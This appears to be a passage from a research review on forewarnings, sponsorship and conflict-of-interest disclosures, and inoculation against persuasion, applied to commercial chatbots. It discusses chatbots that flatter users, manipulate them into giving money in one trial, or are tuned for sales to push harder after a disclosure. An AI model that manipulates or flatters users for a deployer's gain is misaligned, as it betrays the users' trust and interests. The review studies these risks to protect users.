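Participants in forewarning experiments usually hear or read the warning because the experimenter presents it to them, but people browsing the internet or watching television can miss one. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, reviewed 21 studies of notices telling audiences that content was sponsored and found that awareness of the notices was rather low. People who did notice them used their persuasion knowledge more, although they may already have been more suspicious of advertising.

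Longer notices seem to help. *Sponsorship disclosure* (Boerman et al., 2012) compared 116 television viewers who saw no notice, a three-second notice or a six-second one. The six-second notice in particular made viewers recognize the advertising and, as a result, distrust it.

A label also adds little if people can already see who is selling. Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, showed participants a Facebook advertisement posted by either a brand or a celebrity, with or without the word "Sponsored". The label affected people's use of persuasion knowledge only when the celebrity had posted the advertisement. A brand's name already reveals its commercial motive, whereas a celebrity might simply like the product. The label made people more likely to recognize the celebrity's post as advertising. Those who recognized it trusted it less, and those who trusted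 it less were less willing to like, share or comment on it.

As with the celebrity's post, users can't tell from an assistant's reply whether someone paid for the recommendation. They should therefore learn more from a label in a general-purpose chatbot than in one that carries a shop's name and obviously sells its goods. This is an inference from one experiment on Facebook, where people did not talk to the celebrity.

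*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on labels that disclose sponsorship. The labels made people more likely to recognize advertising, understand its purpose and resist it. They also lowered people's ratings of the advertised brand, the source and the content's credibility. Credibility ratings measure perception, while brand ratings come closer to measuring influence, so the labels appear to have affected both. The effects depended on the label's wording and timing and on whether people were aware of it.

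Eisend and colleagues also separated two possible effects of a label. It may help viewers recognize an advertisement, and it may help them understand that its maker intends to change their opinion. In their statistical model, recognition improved viewers' memory of the brand without changing their opinion of it. Understanding the intent did change their opinion, but it did not affect memory. A label that viewers merely recognize could therefore help the advertiser by making the brand more memorable. If the same holds for chatbots, a bare "Sponsored" or "AI" tag would protect users only when they also ask what the company wants from them.

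There is less evidence about purchases. The Facebook experiment measured people's willingness to spread the advertisement, not to buy the product. Eisend and colleagues expected labels to reduce intentions to buy, but do not list this among their main findings. Even a clear fall in intentions would not prove a fall in sales. The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues recorded what people chose, but its result was inconclusive.

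### When the discount fades and the message stays

Some disclosures come only after the content, such as sponsors' names in a programme's closing credits. Research on memory suggests that these late disclosures may lose their effect over time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. Hovland first proposed that people forget a doubtful source and remember the arguments. In later experiments, people could often still name the source, so he and Walter Weiss suggested that people stop connecting it with the message. Researchers in the 1980s proposed instead that both the message and the reason for doubting it lose influence, but that the reason for doubt loses influence faster when it comes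 after the message.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from experiments that gave people a reason to doubt a message, such as an untrustworthy source or a note that its conclusion was false. Researchers measured opinions soon after the message and again later, typically after more than two weeks. Agreement fell over time when the message came with a reason to trust it (d = −0.21) and rose slightly when it came with a reason for doubt (d = 0.08). But opinions rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average the doubted messages gained influence only relative to the trusted ones.

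Agreement clearly increased, by about 0.25, when the reason for doubt came after the message and people were also able and motivated to think about the arguments, for instance because the topic affected them or they knew a lot about it. When the reason for doubt came first, agreement did not rise significantly, however involved people were. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the reason for doubt, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered it.

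These findings support putting a notice before the conversation, where it can shape how users interpret what they read. Revealing a chatbot's instructions only afterwards might reduce the chatbot's influence that day but not two weeks later, and the risk would be greatest for users who had thought hard about what it told them. Reminders might also help, though the evidence is weak. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, agreement changed by −0.21 over time when the researchers reminded people of the doubtful source just before asking again, and by 0.11 when they did not, but both intervals include zero. Many of the other experiments were also small, typically with 27 people per group, which is too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.2.

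### From fixed messages to conversations

The messages in these experiments were short and not interactive. In the sleeper-effect research, messages averaged 510 words, nearly all were one-sided, and 88% of the data sets came from university students. Counterarguing may protect a warned user less against a chatbot than against an essay, because the chatbot can ask what troubles her about its argument and reply to that point. She can also ask the chatbot for the strongest evidence against its own position, though whether that helps depends partly on the deployer's instructions.

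Conversation also takes up attention. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on consumer research, summarizes work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how easily a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have available. A user who is reading replies, deciding what to ask next and perhaps worrying about a family member may have little left. In Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis, ordinary filler tasks were distracting enough to remove resistance, and a conversation could have the same effect.

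Another difference is that participants heard the appeal within minutes of the warning, while someone may use an assistant for months after dismissing a notice on the first day. The experiments don't directly measure how much effect a warning still has after that long. The user might stop thinking about it, or she might get better at spotting the tactic it described as she sees more examples.

The research gives some reason to expect warnings to work when a chatbot argues against a user's view on a matter she cares about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political trial is consistent with this. Its d of 0.25 is smaller than the average of 0.38 for warnings in Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis, but the two figures come from different populations and kinds of notice. The older experiments are much less informative about a chatbot that agrees with the user, because almost all of them warned people about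 someone who was going to disagree.

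## Experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they can gain something, such as a commission, from advice that is supposed to serve someone else. In the forewarning experiments, warned and unwarned people heard the same speech. But a human adviser who has to disclose a conflict can change the advice, and the recipient may have to turn it down face to face. Since 2005, researchers have found that disclosure can make the advice worse, make bad advice harder to refuse, make the adviser seem more expert, or make people trust a good adviser less than they should. These experiments used human advisers, so any conclusion about chatbots is an inference.

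### Advisers who exaggerate more after disclosing

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that disclosure can increase the bias in advice and that listeners discount biased advice too little. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes their experiment in detail. The 147 students in the experiment either estimated the value of the coins in six jars or advised the estimators. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the more accurate their estimates were. The advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. For one group of advisers who gained from high estimates, a notice in large bold type below the advice disclosed how they were paid.

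Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48 on average, a little below the true average of $18.16. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $20.16 without disclosure and $24.16 with it.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used four houses in Pittsburgh. The advisers knew each house's tax valuation and what similar houses had sold for. Each adviser advised the same estimator for four rounds. Advisers who had to disclose their incentive copied out the disclosure by hand. The table shows averages for advisers who gained from high estimates.

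| | Coin jars, no disclosure | Coin jars, disclosure | Houses, no disclosure | Houses, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | $18.16 | $18.16 | $190,384 | $190,384 |
| Advice | $20.16 | $24.16 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimate | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

The coin-jar result is weaker than it first looks. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were more scattered and the typical error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. People also tended to underestimate the coins' value, so an exaggerated suggestion could bring them closer to the truth by accident. Estimators earned less with disclosure, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

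Using houses avoided the problem of underestimation. With disclosure, advisers' suggested values rose by about $19,000, but estimators discounted the advice by only about $14,000 more. The average estimate did not rise significantly, but estimators earned significantly less, by over a third. Learning the previous house's sale price in the last two rounds did not noticeably help them.

One reason people discount biased advice too little is anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the size of the US population, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. The suggestions still pulled answers strongly in their direction, and the notices made no significant difference. Only about 28 students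 saw each notice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel freer to do something bad. An adviser who has warned the listener may feel less guilty about misleading her.

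Sunita Sah later replicated the main experiment from the 2011 paper, which also used house prices. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. She found little or no sign that disclosure made advisees' estimates higher or less accurate, or led advisees to discount the advice more. But when she pooled the replication with the original, advisees who had received a disclosure earned less. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms advisees.

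Moral licensing itself has weak support. A team that includes Moore tried to reproduce 25 findings from this literature (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024, *Moral Licensing*). They found licensing in 8% of cases, the opposite effect in 20% and no significant effect in 72%. Those experiments studied people who had done or recalled good deeds, not advisers who had disclosed a conflict. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, licensing appeared after a correction for publication bias when other people could observe the participants (a standardized effect of 0.51) but not when they couldn't (−0.01). The listener always sees an adviser's disclosure, so licensing may be more likely after a disclosure than in the online replications. Strategic exaggeration could explain the coin-jar and house-price results without any licensing.

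Disclosure sometimes improves advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews a series of studies in which having to disclose made working advisers think about the norms of their profession. Disclosure led to better advice when those norms put clients first and worse advice when they favoured profit. A disclosure requirement can also encourage advisers to avoid conflicts so that they can say they have none, provided they know about the requirement before accepting the money.

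Evidence is mixed on whether concern for reputation makes disclosure more effective. Some earlier experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisees could punish advisers or when advisers dealt repeatedly with the same person. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers compete for clients who wanted to know the value of coin jars, and found little bias until they introduced disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor may not notice that her judgement has shifted and may sincerely believe her advice, so the patient has no deliberate lie to detect.

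### Advisees who trust the advice less and follow it more

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied advisees who had to respond in front of their adviser. In the first experiment, members of the public in Pittsburgh chose which of two dice to roll for prizes. One die offered better prizes, including a $20 voucher, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred it. Advisers with a conflict of interest could win a prize only if the advisee picked the worse die. Each adviser handed over a written recommendation and a full list of prizes, then watched the advisee choose. Some advisers also had to write that it was in their interest for the advisee to pick the worse die.

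Among advisees whose adviser recommended the worse die, 53% picked it without disclosure and 81% with disclosure. This comparison could mislead if disclosure changed which advisers gave bad advice, but the gap was similar among all advisees with a conflicted adviser (42% without disclosure and 76% with it). Advisees who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, rating it 2.86 out of 5, compared with 3.35 without disclosure. With better prizes, including a $50 voucher, disclosure raised compliance from 36% to 82%. When only the advisers knew about a prize, disclosure raised compliance from 64% to 87%.

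Sah and her co-authors later tested the same idea on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man in professional dress paid more than 250 passengers $5 each to fill in a short survey, then offered to swap the $5 for a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he also said he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less.

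Sah attributes these results to two kinds of social pressure. The first is reluctance to deny the adviser a reward. Once the man has mentioned his bonus, a passenger who keeps the $5 knows she is depriving him of it, so the disclosure works like a request for a favour. The second is insinuation anxiety, the fear that rejecting advice will look like an accusation. After the disclosure, declining might imply that the passenger thinks the man is dishonest, even if she just prefers the cash.

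In the die-roll experiments, advisees who had received a disclosure said they felt more pressure to help and more discomfort about refusing. They reported this after choosing, so some may have been explaining a choice they had already made. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the social situation but not the information. The table gives results for advisees whose adviser recommended the worse die.

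| Experiment | Situation | Picked the worse die |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disclosure | Adviser discloses | 84% |
| | Third party discloses | 52% |
| Adviser's knowledge | Adviser discloses | 92% |
| | Third party discloses, and the adviser knows | 72% |
| | Third party discloses, and the adviser does not know | 47% |
| Private choice | No disclosure | 15% |
| | Adviser discloses | 59% |
| Choice in front of the adviser, then a chance to reconsider alone | No disclosure | 28%, then 28% |
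| | Adviser discloses | 88%, then 50% |

Advisees refused bad advice more often when a third party, rather than the adviser, disclosed the conflict. A difference in trust does not explain this, because they trusted the advice about equally in both cases. How often they refused depended on whether the adviser would see the refusal as a response to the disclosure.

Third-party disclosure may remove the harm without protecting anyone. After it, 52% of advisees followed bad advice, almost the same as the 53% who did so without disclosure in the first experiment, although the prizes differed slightly between the two experiments. The other remedies also fell short. When advisees chose in private, disclosure still raised compliance from 15% to 59%. Some may have felt obliged because their adviser would still receive a $5 voucher by email if they picked the worse die. A chance to reconsider lowered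 compliance from 88% to 50%. This was still higher than the 28% without disclosure, but the difference was not significant, with only 49 people in the comparison.

The prizes in all these experiments were small, so people lost little by giving in to the adviser. Sah and colleagues found no weakening of the effect when they raised the stakes, but people may still be less likely to follow advice out of politeness when choosing a mortgage than when choosing a gift card.

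The first die-roll experiment also provides weak evidence of moral licensing. Advisers whose advisee picked the worse die could then roll either die themselves. Of those who had disclosed their incentive, 62% chose the better die, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and her co-authors suggest that advisers who had hidden their incentive chose the worse die to convince themselves that their advice had been fair. The second experiment showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant. Disclosure did not significantly increase the share of advisers who recommended the worse die in either experiment.

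Sah also reviews a field trial at the Cleveland Clinic that included about 1,900 patients. To avoid social pressure, the hospital wrote to patients before their appointments about doctors who had financial ties of $20,000 or more with industry. Afterwards, 57% of patients were aware of the ties, but the letter had no significant effect on trust or on missed and cancelled appointments. Of those who remembered the letter, 6% said that it had changed their opinion of the doctor. These results suggest that people can understand a disclosure and see no reason to act on it, especially when finding another doctor would be difficult, but they do not show whether patients judged the medical advice differently.

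### Disclosures that signal expertise

A disclosure can also raise trust. Sah and her colleagues studied more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men they had early prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation have similar outcomes for this condition. Some surgeons mentioned that being surgeons biased them towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of the patients who had heard this had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the others. The two groups' preferences had not differed significantly beforehand, but surgeons who admitted a bias may also have differed in other ways, for example by recommending surgery more warmly.

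The researchers then ran a randomized experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon. Of the men who saw him disclose his bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who did not. Men who saw the disclosure rated the surgeon's expertise more highly, and this statistically explained the difference in their choices.

The wording of the disclosure may account for much of this. The actor added, "Remember, I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation," which gave a credential as well as disclosing a bias, and the experiment did not separate the two. The bias also came from the surgeon's training, not from a payment.

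Another set of experiments did involve a payment. Participants aged 18 to 24 read a real blogger's post about making a small apartment look bigger. The post praised a website for finding apartments, and some participants also read, in large bold type, that the website had paid for the review. Those who saw this disclosure were more likely to say they would follow the blogger's advice or click on the link, and they rated her expertise more highly. Fewer than half of them remembered the disclosure. When the researchers asked people to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, the post became less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as it was without a disclosure.

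In the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues, by contrast, sponsorship labels lowered credibility on average. Sah's explanation is that people who barely register a notice may conclude only that a company thought the writer worth paying, whereas people who think about it consider why the company paid. If so, a notice that users skim past could be worse than none. Sah therefore recommends disclosing the conflict clearly before the advice and encouraging people to think about the disclosure.

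### Good advisers who lose trust

The advisers in the die-roll study mostly gave bad advice, so any loss of trust was deserved. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler ran six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers gave good advice but still disclosed a conflict. In the first, 374 working adults chose between two sets of prizes online. The adviser recommended the better set and, in the disclosure group, also said they would receive $10 if the participant chose it.

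The disclosure raised the share of participants who wanted a different adviser from 14% to 33%. It lowered the share who chose the better set from 93% to 85%. Even among participants who could see every prize and judge the advice, 13% chose the worse set after a disclosure, compared with 4% without one. In a second experiment, participants could take a guaranteed sum or whatever share of $10 their adviser had decided to give them. On average, those who had received a disclosure were willing to rely on the adviser only if the guaranteed sum was $3.13 or less, compared with $3.69 for the others.

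Sah and Feiler call this loss of trust the disclosure penalty. They argue that people treat a conflict of interest as evidence of bad character, whatever the quality of the advice. Even when advisers volunteered the information, saying "I would like you to know" instead of "I am required to tell you", disclosure raised the share of people who wanted a new adviser from 27% to 50%.

The penalty disappeared when advisers recommended the option that earned them nothing. About a fifth of participants wanted a new adviser, with or without disclosure. Sah and Feiler think two effects cancelled out, because the disclosure revealed a conflict but also showed that the adviser had given up a bonus. In a further experiment, some participants received a disclosure which also explained that the adviser had no control over the bonus. Of these participants, 7% wanted a new adviser, compared with 18% after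 an ordinary disclosure and 14% after no disclosure. Neither the 7% nor the 18% differed significantly from the 14%, but participants rated the adviser as more trustworthy after the disclosure with the explanation than after no disclosure.

These participants read their advice on a screen, with no adviser watching, and disclosure made them less likely to follow it. In the die-roll experiments, where the adviser was present or had just left, disclosure made participants more likely to follow the advice. The quality of the advice also differed between the experiments, but the contrast fits Sah's view that the rise in compliance comes from social pressure.

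### Which of these effects need a human adviser

A chatbot has no commission to lose, and users normally decide without anyone watching, so most of the social pressure in the die-roll and ferry experiments should be absent. The shopping trial by Salvi and colleagues, which did use AI, is consistent with this. Disclosure in that trial probably raised sponsored choices by no more than about a point, if at all, compared with a 28-point rise in compliance in the first die-roll experiment.

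Users may still feel some pressure to follow the advice if they think of the people who benefit. Suppose the relationship app adds, "Our commission on each session keeps this service free." The user who quarrelled with her sister might book a session partly to support an app she likes, much as the advisees who chose in private gave up better prizes to benefit a stranger who had already left. A user who is attached to a companion chatbot might also feel uncomfortable acting as if she distrusted it. I am extrapolating both possibilities from experiments on human advisers. If they are right, it would be safer to disclose the commission in a notice outside the conversation, ideally from someone other than the company, than to have the chatbot mention it while recommending the session.

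The expertise cue seems more likely to carry over to chatbots, since people only need to read a sentence and draw a conclusion from it, as the blogger's readers did without ever having met her. A chatbot that introduces itself as a bank's own assistant, trained on the bank's products, would disclose a bias and a credential together, as the surgeon did.

The human experiments give less support to the idea that a chatbot that admits to flattering people might also seem unusually honest. Advisees in the die-roll study did not rate advisers who disclosed as more honest, and the surgeon and the blogger gained trust mainly because they seemed more expert. The trials of commercial disclosures discussed below, including one with a bank's chatbot, give more direct evidence on these questions.

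How much disclosure reduces users' trust in a chatbot depends on whom they blame for its incentives. Users might excuse the chatbot because it did not choose its incentives, just as participants excused advisers who had no control over their bonus. Or they might blame the company that chose the incentives and reject the chatbot's good advice along with the bad.

Disclosure could also lead a chatbot to exaggerate more, as the advisers did, although software feels no guilt that a disclosure could relieve. The people who build and run the chatbot may feel that users have been warned. They could also make it exaggerate more without meaning to. Suppose the app's owner tries several system prompts and keeps whichever sells the most counselling. A mild recommendation might sell best before the notice. Once users start discounting what the chatbot tells them, a more forceful one might sell better,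 and the owner would switch to it just by following the sales figures. Training a model to increase sales could have the same result. However, a company that has to disclose a commission might give it up so that it can advertise impartial advice, as some human advisers do.

A trial that keeps the chatbot the same, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's did, can measure how a notice affects users but cannot detect any of these reactions. If Cain and his co-authors had kept the advice fixed in their house-price experiment, disclosure would probably have looked helpful. Estimators who received a disclosure took about $26,000 off the advice. Taking the same amount off the $236,000 that advisers suggested without disclosure would have made their average estimate about $211,000, which is closer to the true average of $190,000 than the $221,000 that estimators gave without a disclosure. Their actual average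 with disclosure was about $230,000, because the advisers had raised their suggestions. To test for the same problem with AI, researchers would have to let a deployer adjust the chatbot after adding the notice, and then measure how well users are advised.

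## Trials of inoculation and prebunking

Inoculation gives people part of a defence against persuasion beforehand, whereas a forewarning or a disclosed commission puts them on their guard and leaves them to work out their own. The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, in which a weakened germ prepares the body for a stronger one. Researchers have since used the idea in games and short videos to counter misinformation, and two recent trials tested related training on people who then talked to a persuasive or manipulative chatbot.

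### Threat and practice

McGuire worked with beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People have rarely had to defend a belief like this, so they have few answers ready when someone attacks it. In his treatment, people first learned that others might attack their belief, which he expected would threaten them and motivate them to prepare. They then saw weak versions of the attack together with refutations, or wrote refutations themselves.

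A forewarning alone alerts people to a threat but gives them no practice in arguing against it. In Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis, warnings stopped working when a distracting task kept people from thinking of objections. People who have practised already have a few objections in mind, so they should depend less on having time to think without distraction before the appeal.

Suppose the relationship app's developers wanted to inoculate the user who quarrelled with her sister. In a tendency warning, they would tell her that the chatbot often takes the user's side. For an inoculation, they would add a short example in which the chatbot assures another user that he was right to stop speaking to his brother. They would point out that the chatbot never asked what the brother had said, and might have her write the missing question.

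McGuire found that a "supportive" treatment, which gave people only arguments in favour of their belief, protected them less than exposure to refuted attacks did. Komissarov (2026) applies this finding to teaching people about AI in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*. He argues that telling students that chatbots invent facts resembles a supportive treatment, because the students never experience being fooled. He proposes that they encounter such failures in a course, while little is at stake.

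In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted a later attack better than people who received no treatment, with a d of 0.43. This places the average inoculated person at about the 67th percentile of resistance in the untreated group. Inoculation also worked better than supportive arguments. Wood and Quinn's estimate for bare warnings was only slightly smaller, at 0.38. But the two meta-analyses covered different topics and attacks, so the difference does not measure how much the practice adds to a warning.

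Banas and Rains also found that inoculation protected people against arguments they had not rehearsed, an effect researchers call umbrella protection. Resistance did not increase significantly with how threatened people felt, so their results fit the threat half of McGuire's theory less well. Questionnaires may measure threat badly, or practice at answering arguments may account for most of the resistance. If practice matters more, a notice that alarms users about a chatbot without giving them any answers to its arguments would leave out the more useful part.

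### From arguments to techniques

Nobody could refute in advance every argument a chatbot might make. Refuting particular arguments also protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Researchers at Cambridge, including Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, therefore began to teach people about the techniques that recur in many misleading messages. They call this prebunking.

Their best-known tool is *Bad News*, an online game that takes about 15 minutes and has been played more than a million times. The player acts as a producer of fake news who tries to gain followers without losing all credibility, using six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Another game, *Go Viral!*, takes about five minutes and covers three techniques for spreading falsehoods about COVID-19.

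Videos can reach more people than games. In a field experiment that Komissarov describes, the Cambridge researchers and their colleagues ran 90-second videos as YouTube ads about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. The videos reached about 5.4 million people for roughly five US cents per view, and viewers became significantly better at identifying manipulative content.

Recognizing a persuasion technique doesn't establish whether a claim is true, since an honest doctor may use emotional language and a fraudster may write calmly. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but did not help them tell true from false unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Such training would also do little against the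 truthful sycophant in Chandra's model, which misleads the user by selecting accurate facts and needs no suspicious wording.

### Better judgement or more distrust?

In early trials of the games, researchers reported that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. Players who had simply become more suspicious of all news would have done the same. In some of these trials, the researchers also collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or the published paper.

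Suppose a player judges 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. Before the game, she accepts 93 of the true headlines and 69 of the false ones. Afterwards, she accepts 69 of the true ones and 31 of the false ones. The game seems to have sharpened her judgement, because she now accepts fewer than half as many false headlines, and the gap between her acceptance rates for true and false headlines has grown from 24 percentage points to 38.

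Signal detection theory, a method for separating people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes, leads to a different conclusion. It assumes that some headlines strike her as more credible than others, that the credibility of true and false headlines follows two overlapping bell curves, and that she accepts every headline above some cutoff. Her discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

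d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted).

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. Before the game, her d′ is about 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Afterwards it is about 0.5 − (−0.5), which is also 1. She has only raised her cutoff, so she rejects 24 more true headlines along with 38 more false ones. If she had still accepted 93 true headlines but only 31 false ones, her d′ would have risen to about 2.

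When people answer on a rating scale, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The player in the example has an AUC of about 0.76 both before and after the game. Higham and his co-authors recommend AUC because the gap between the average ratings of true and false items, which many trials report as discernment, can grow when people merely change their cutoffs.

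Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied the method to five earlier papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They also calculated a bias score from −1 to 1, where a higher score means a stronger tendency to call everything false. The table gives some of their results.

| Data set | People | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
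|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, survey inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 trial, players | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 trial, control group | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 trial, players | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 trial, control group | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In the reanalysis, bias toward calling news false rose in all eight groups of players, significantly in seven. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games made people call more news false, including true news, and did not improve their ability to tell true from fake when the items were comparable. The survey inside *Bad News* did find an improvement in that ability, but it used only five items. The researchers wrote the three false items to illustrate techniques from the game and based the two true items on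 real events. A player could have learned to spot that style of false item without getting better at judging ordinary news.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion from a larger set of data. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a model that estimates effects within each experiment and across all of them. Both games and videos improved discrimination without making participants generally more sceptical or more credulous. The team included van der Linden, who helped develop *Bad News*, and Stephan Lewandowsky, who has also worked on prebunking. Both had an interest in the result, as well as detailed knowledge of the experiments.

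The two analyses' results on discrimination are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the 2023 reanalysis, the AUC rose by between 0 and 0.03 in the eight groups of players and changed by between −0.01 and 0.02 in the five control groups. A trial with 100 people could easily miss a gain that small, which an analysis of 37,000 people is much more likely to detect. The disagreement about bias is harder to resolve. Rating news twice may explain part of the rise in players' bias, since bias also rose a little in every control group, but the players' increase was usually much larger. Both teams used signal detection, so their results probably differ because of the experiments they included, the groups they compared or how they modelled the data.

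A new trial by researchers outside both teams found some benefit and no added distrust. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) first used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. They then taught 13 groups of strategies to some of the 749 American adults in the trial, who practised on three claims with feedback. One version of the lesson added a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. All participants then rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7, including false claims that were all written by GPT-4o.

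The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full lesson than with no lesson, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.15). The AUC, a secondary measure, rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which narrowly reached significance. The benefit was clearer for topics people found unfamiliar, where the gap widened by 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group (5.08 to 5.09).

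Guo and colleagues also gave the lesson to language models, which rated the same claims. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the strategies without the reminder, it rated true claims as less believable, and the gap between its ratings of true and false claims fell from 0.88 points to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96. People did not need the reminder to keep believing true claims, but it is only one sentence long, and a company that taught users about manipulative chatbots could easily include it.

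In these trials, people read claims once rather than having a conversation. The games also teach people about the content of messages, but not why an assistant might have learned to produce them.

### Playing a language model in training

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested *LLMimic*, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model and go through three stages of its training. Of the interventions tested in these trials, it comes closest to telling users what training optimizes.

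In the first stage, players predict the next word of a text, and a number called the loss falls when they choose well. One example is a sentence that invites a gender stereotype and another is a manipulative film dialogue, to show that a model can learn stereotypes and manipulation from its data. In the second stage, players imitate sample answers. One sample suggests that New York was once considered the capital of the United States, and the tutorial then asks for the capital. Players score by answering "New York" because the training rewards them for matching the sample rather than being correct. They also write a persuasive message about losing weight.

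In the last stage, a reward model ranks two answers, and players score by choosing the one it ranks higher. It ranks refusals above harmful answers, but it also gives higher ranks to answers that persuade through emotion or adapt to the individual user. Players therefore experience a simplified version of the process that Shapira and his co-authors analysed. The tutorial describes language models in general and does not disclose how the developer trained any particular assistant.

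Fan and colleagues randomly assigned people to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. The second had instructions to manipulate the person into handing over money for no stated cause. The third helped with a hotel booking and promoted hotels marked "Featured". The table shows how many people gave money or picked the promoted hotel.

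| Chatbot's aim | After the video | After *LLMimic* |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% of 54 | 69.2% of 52 |
| Money for no cause | 32.4% of 34 | 26.2% of 42 |
| Promoted hotel | 60.0% of 45 | 44.7% of 47 |
| All three | 59.4% of 133 | 48.2% of 141 |

After adjusting for the scenario and for people's earlier experience of AI and persuasion, Fan and colleagues estimated that the tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), with a confidence interval from 1% to 66%. Without adjustment, the difference between the control group (59.4% persuaded) and the *LLMimic* group (48.2%) was not significant (p ≈ 0.06). Slightly more of the *LLMimic* group also met the manipulative chatbot, which persuaded the fewest people. With the same mix of scenarios, about 58% of the control group would have been persuaded, so the mix explains nearly two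 points of the 11-point difference. The effect was not significant in any single scenario.

The tutorial clearly raised how much people said they knew about AI. They scored 55.2 out of 70 on a ten-question literacy scale, compared with 51.4 after the video. The largest difference was in whether they said they could explain how developers train AI from data (5.5 against 4.4 out of 7). They also felt better able to use AI for everyday goals and to weigh its advantages and disadvantages.

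It did not significantly change their confidence that they would notice AI influencing their decisions (5.5 versus 5.4) or that they could prevent it (5.5 versus 5.4). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Literacy scores did not explain the drop in persuasion either, since people who scored higher were no less likely to be persuaded after the researchers controlled for other factors. If learning how training works did protect people, the questionnaire did not detect the knowledge that protected them.

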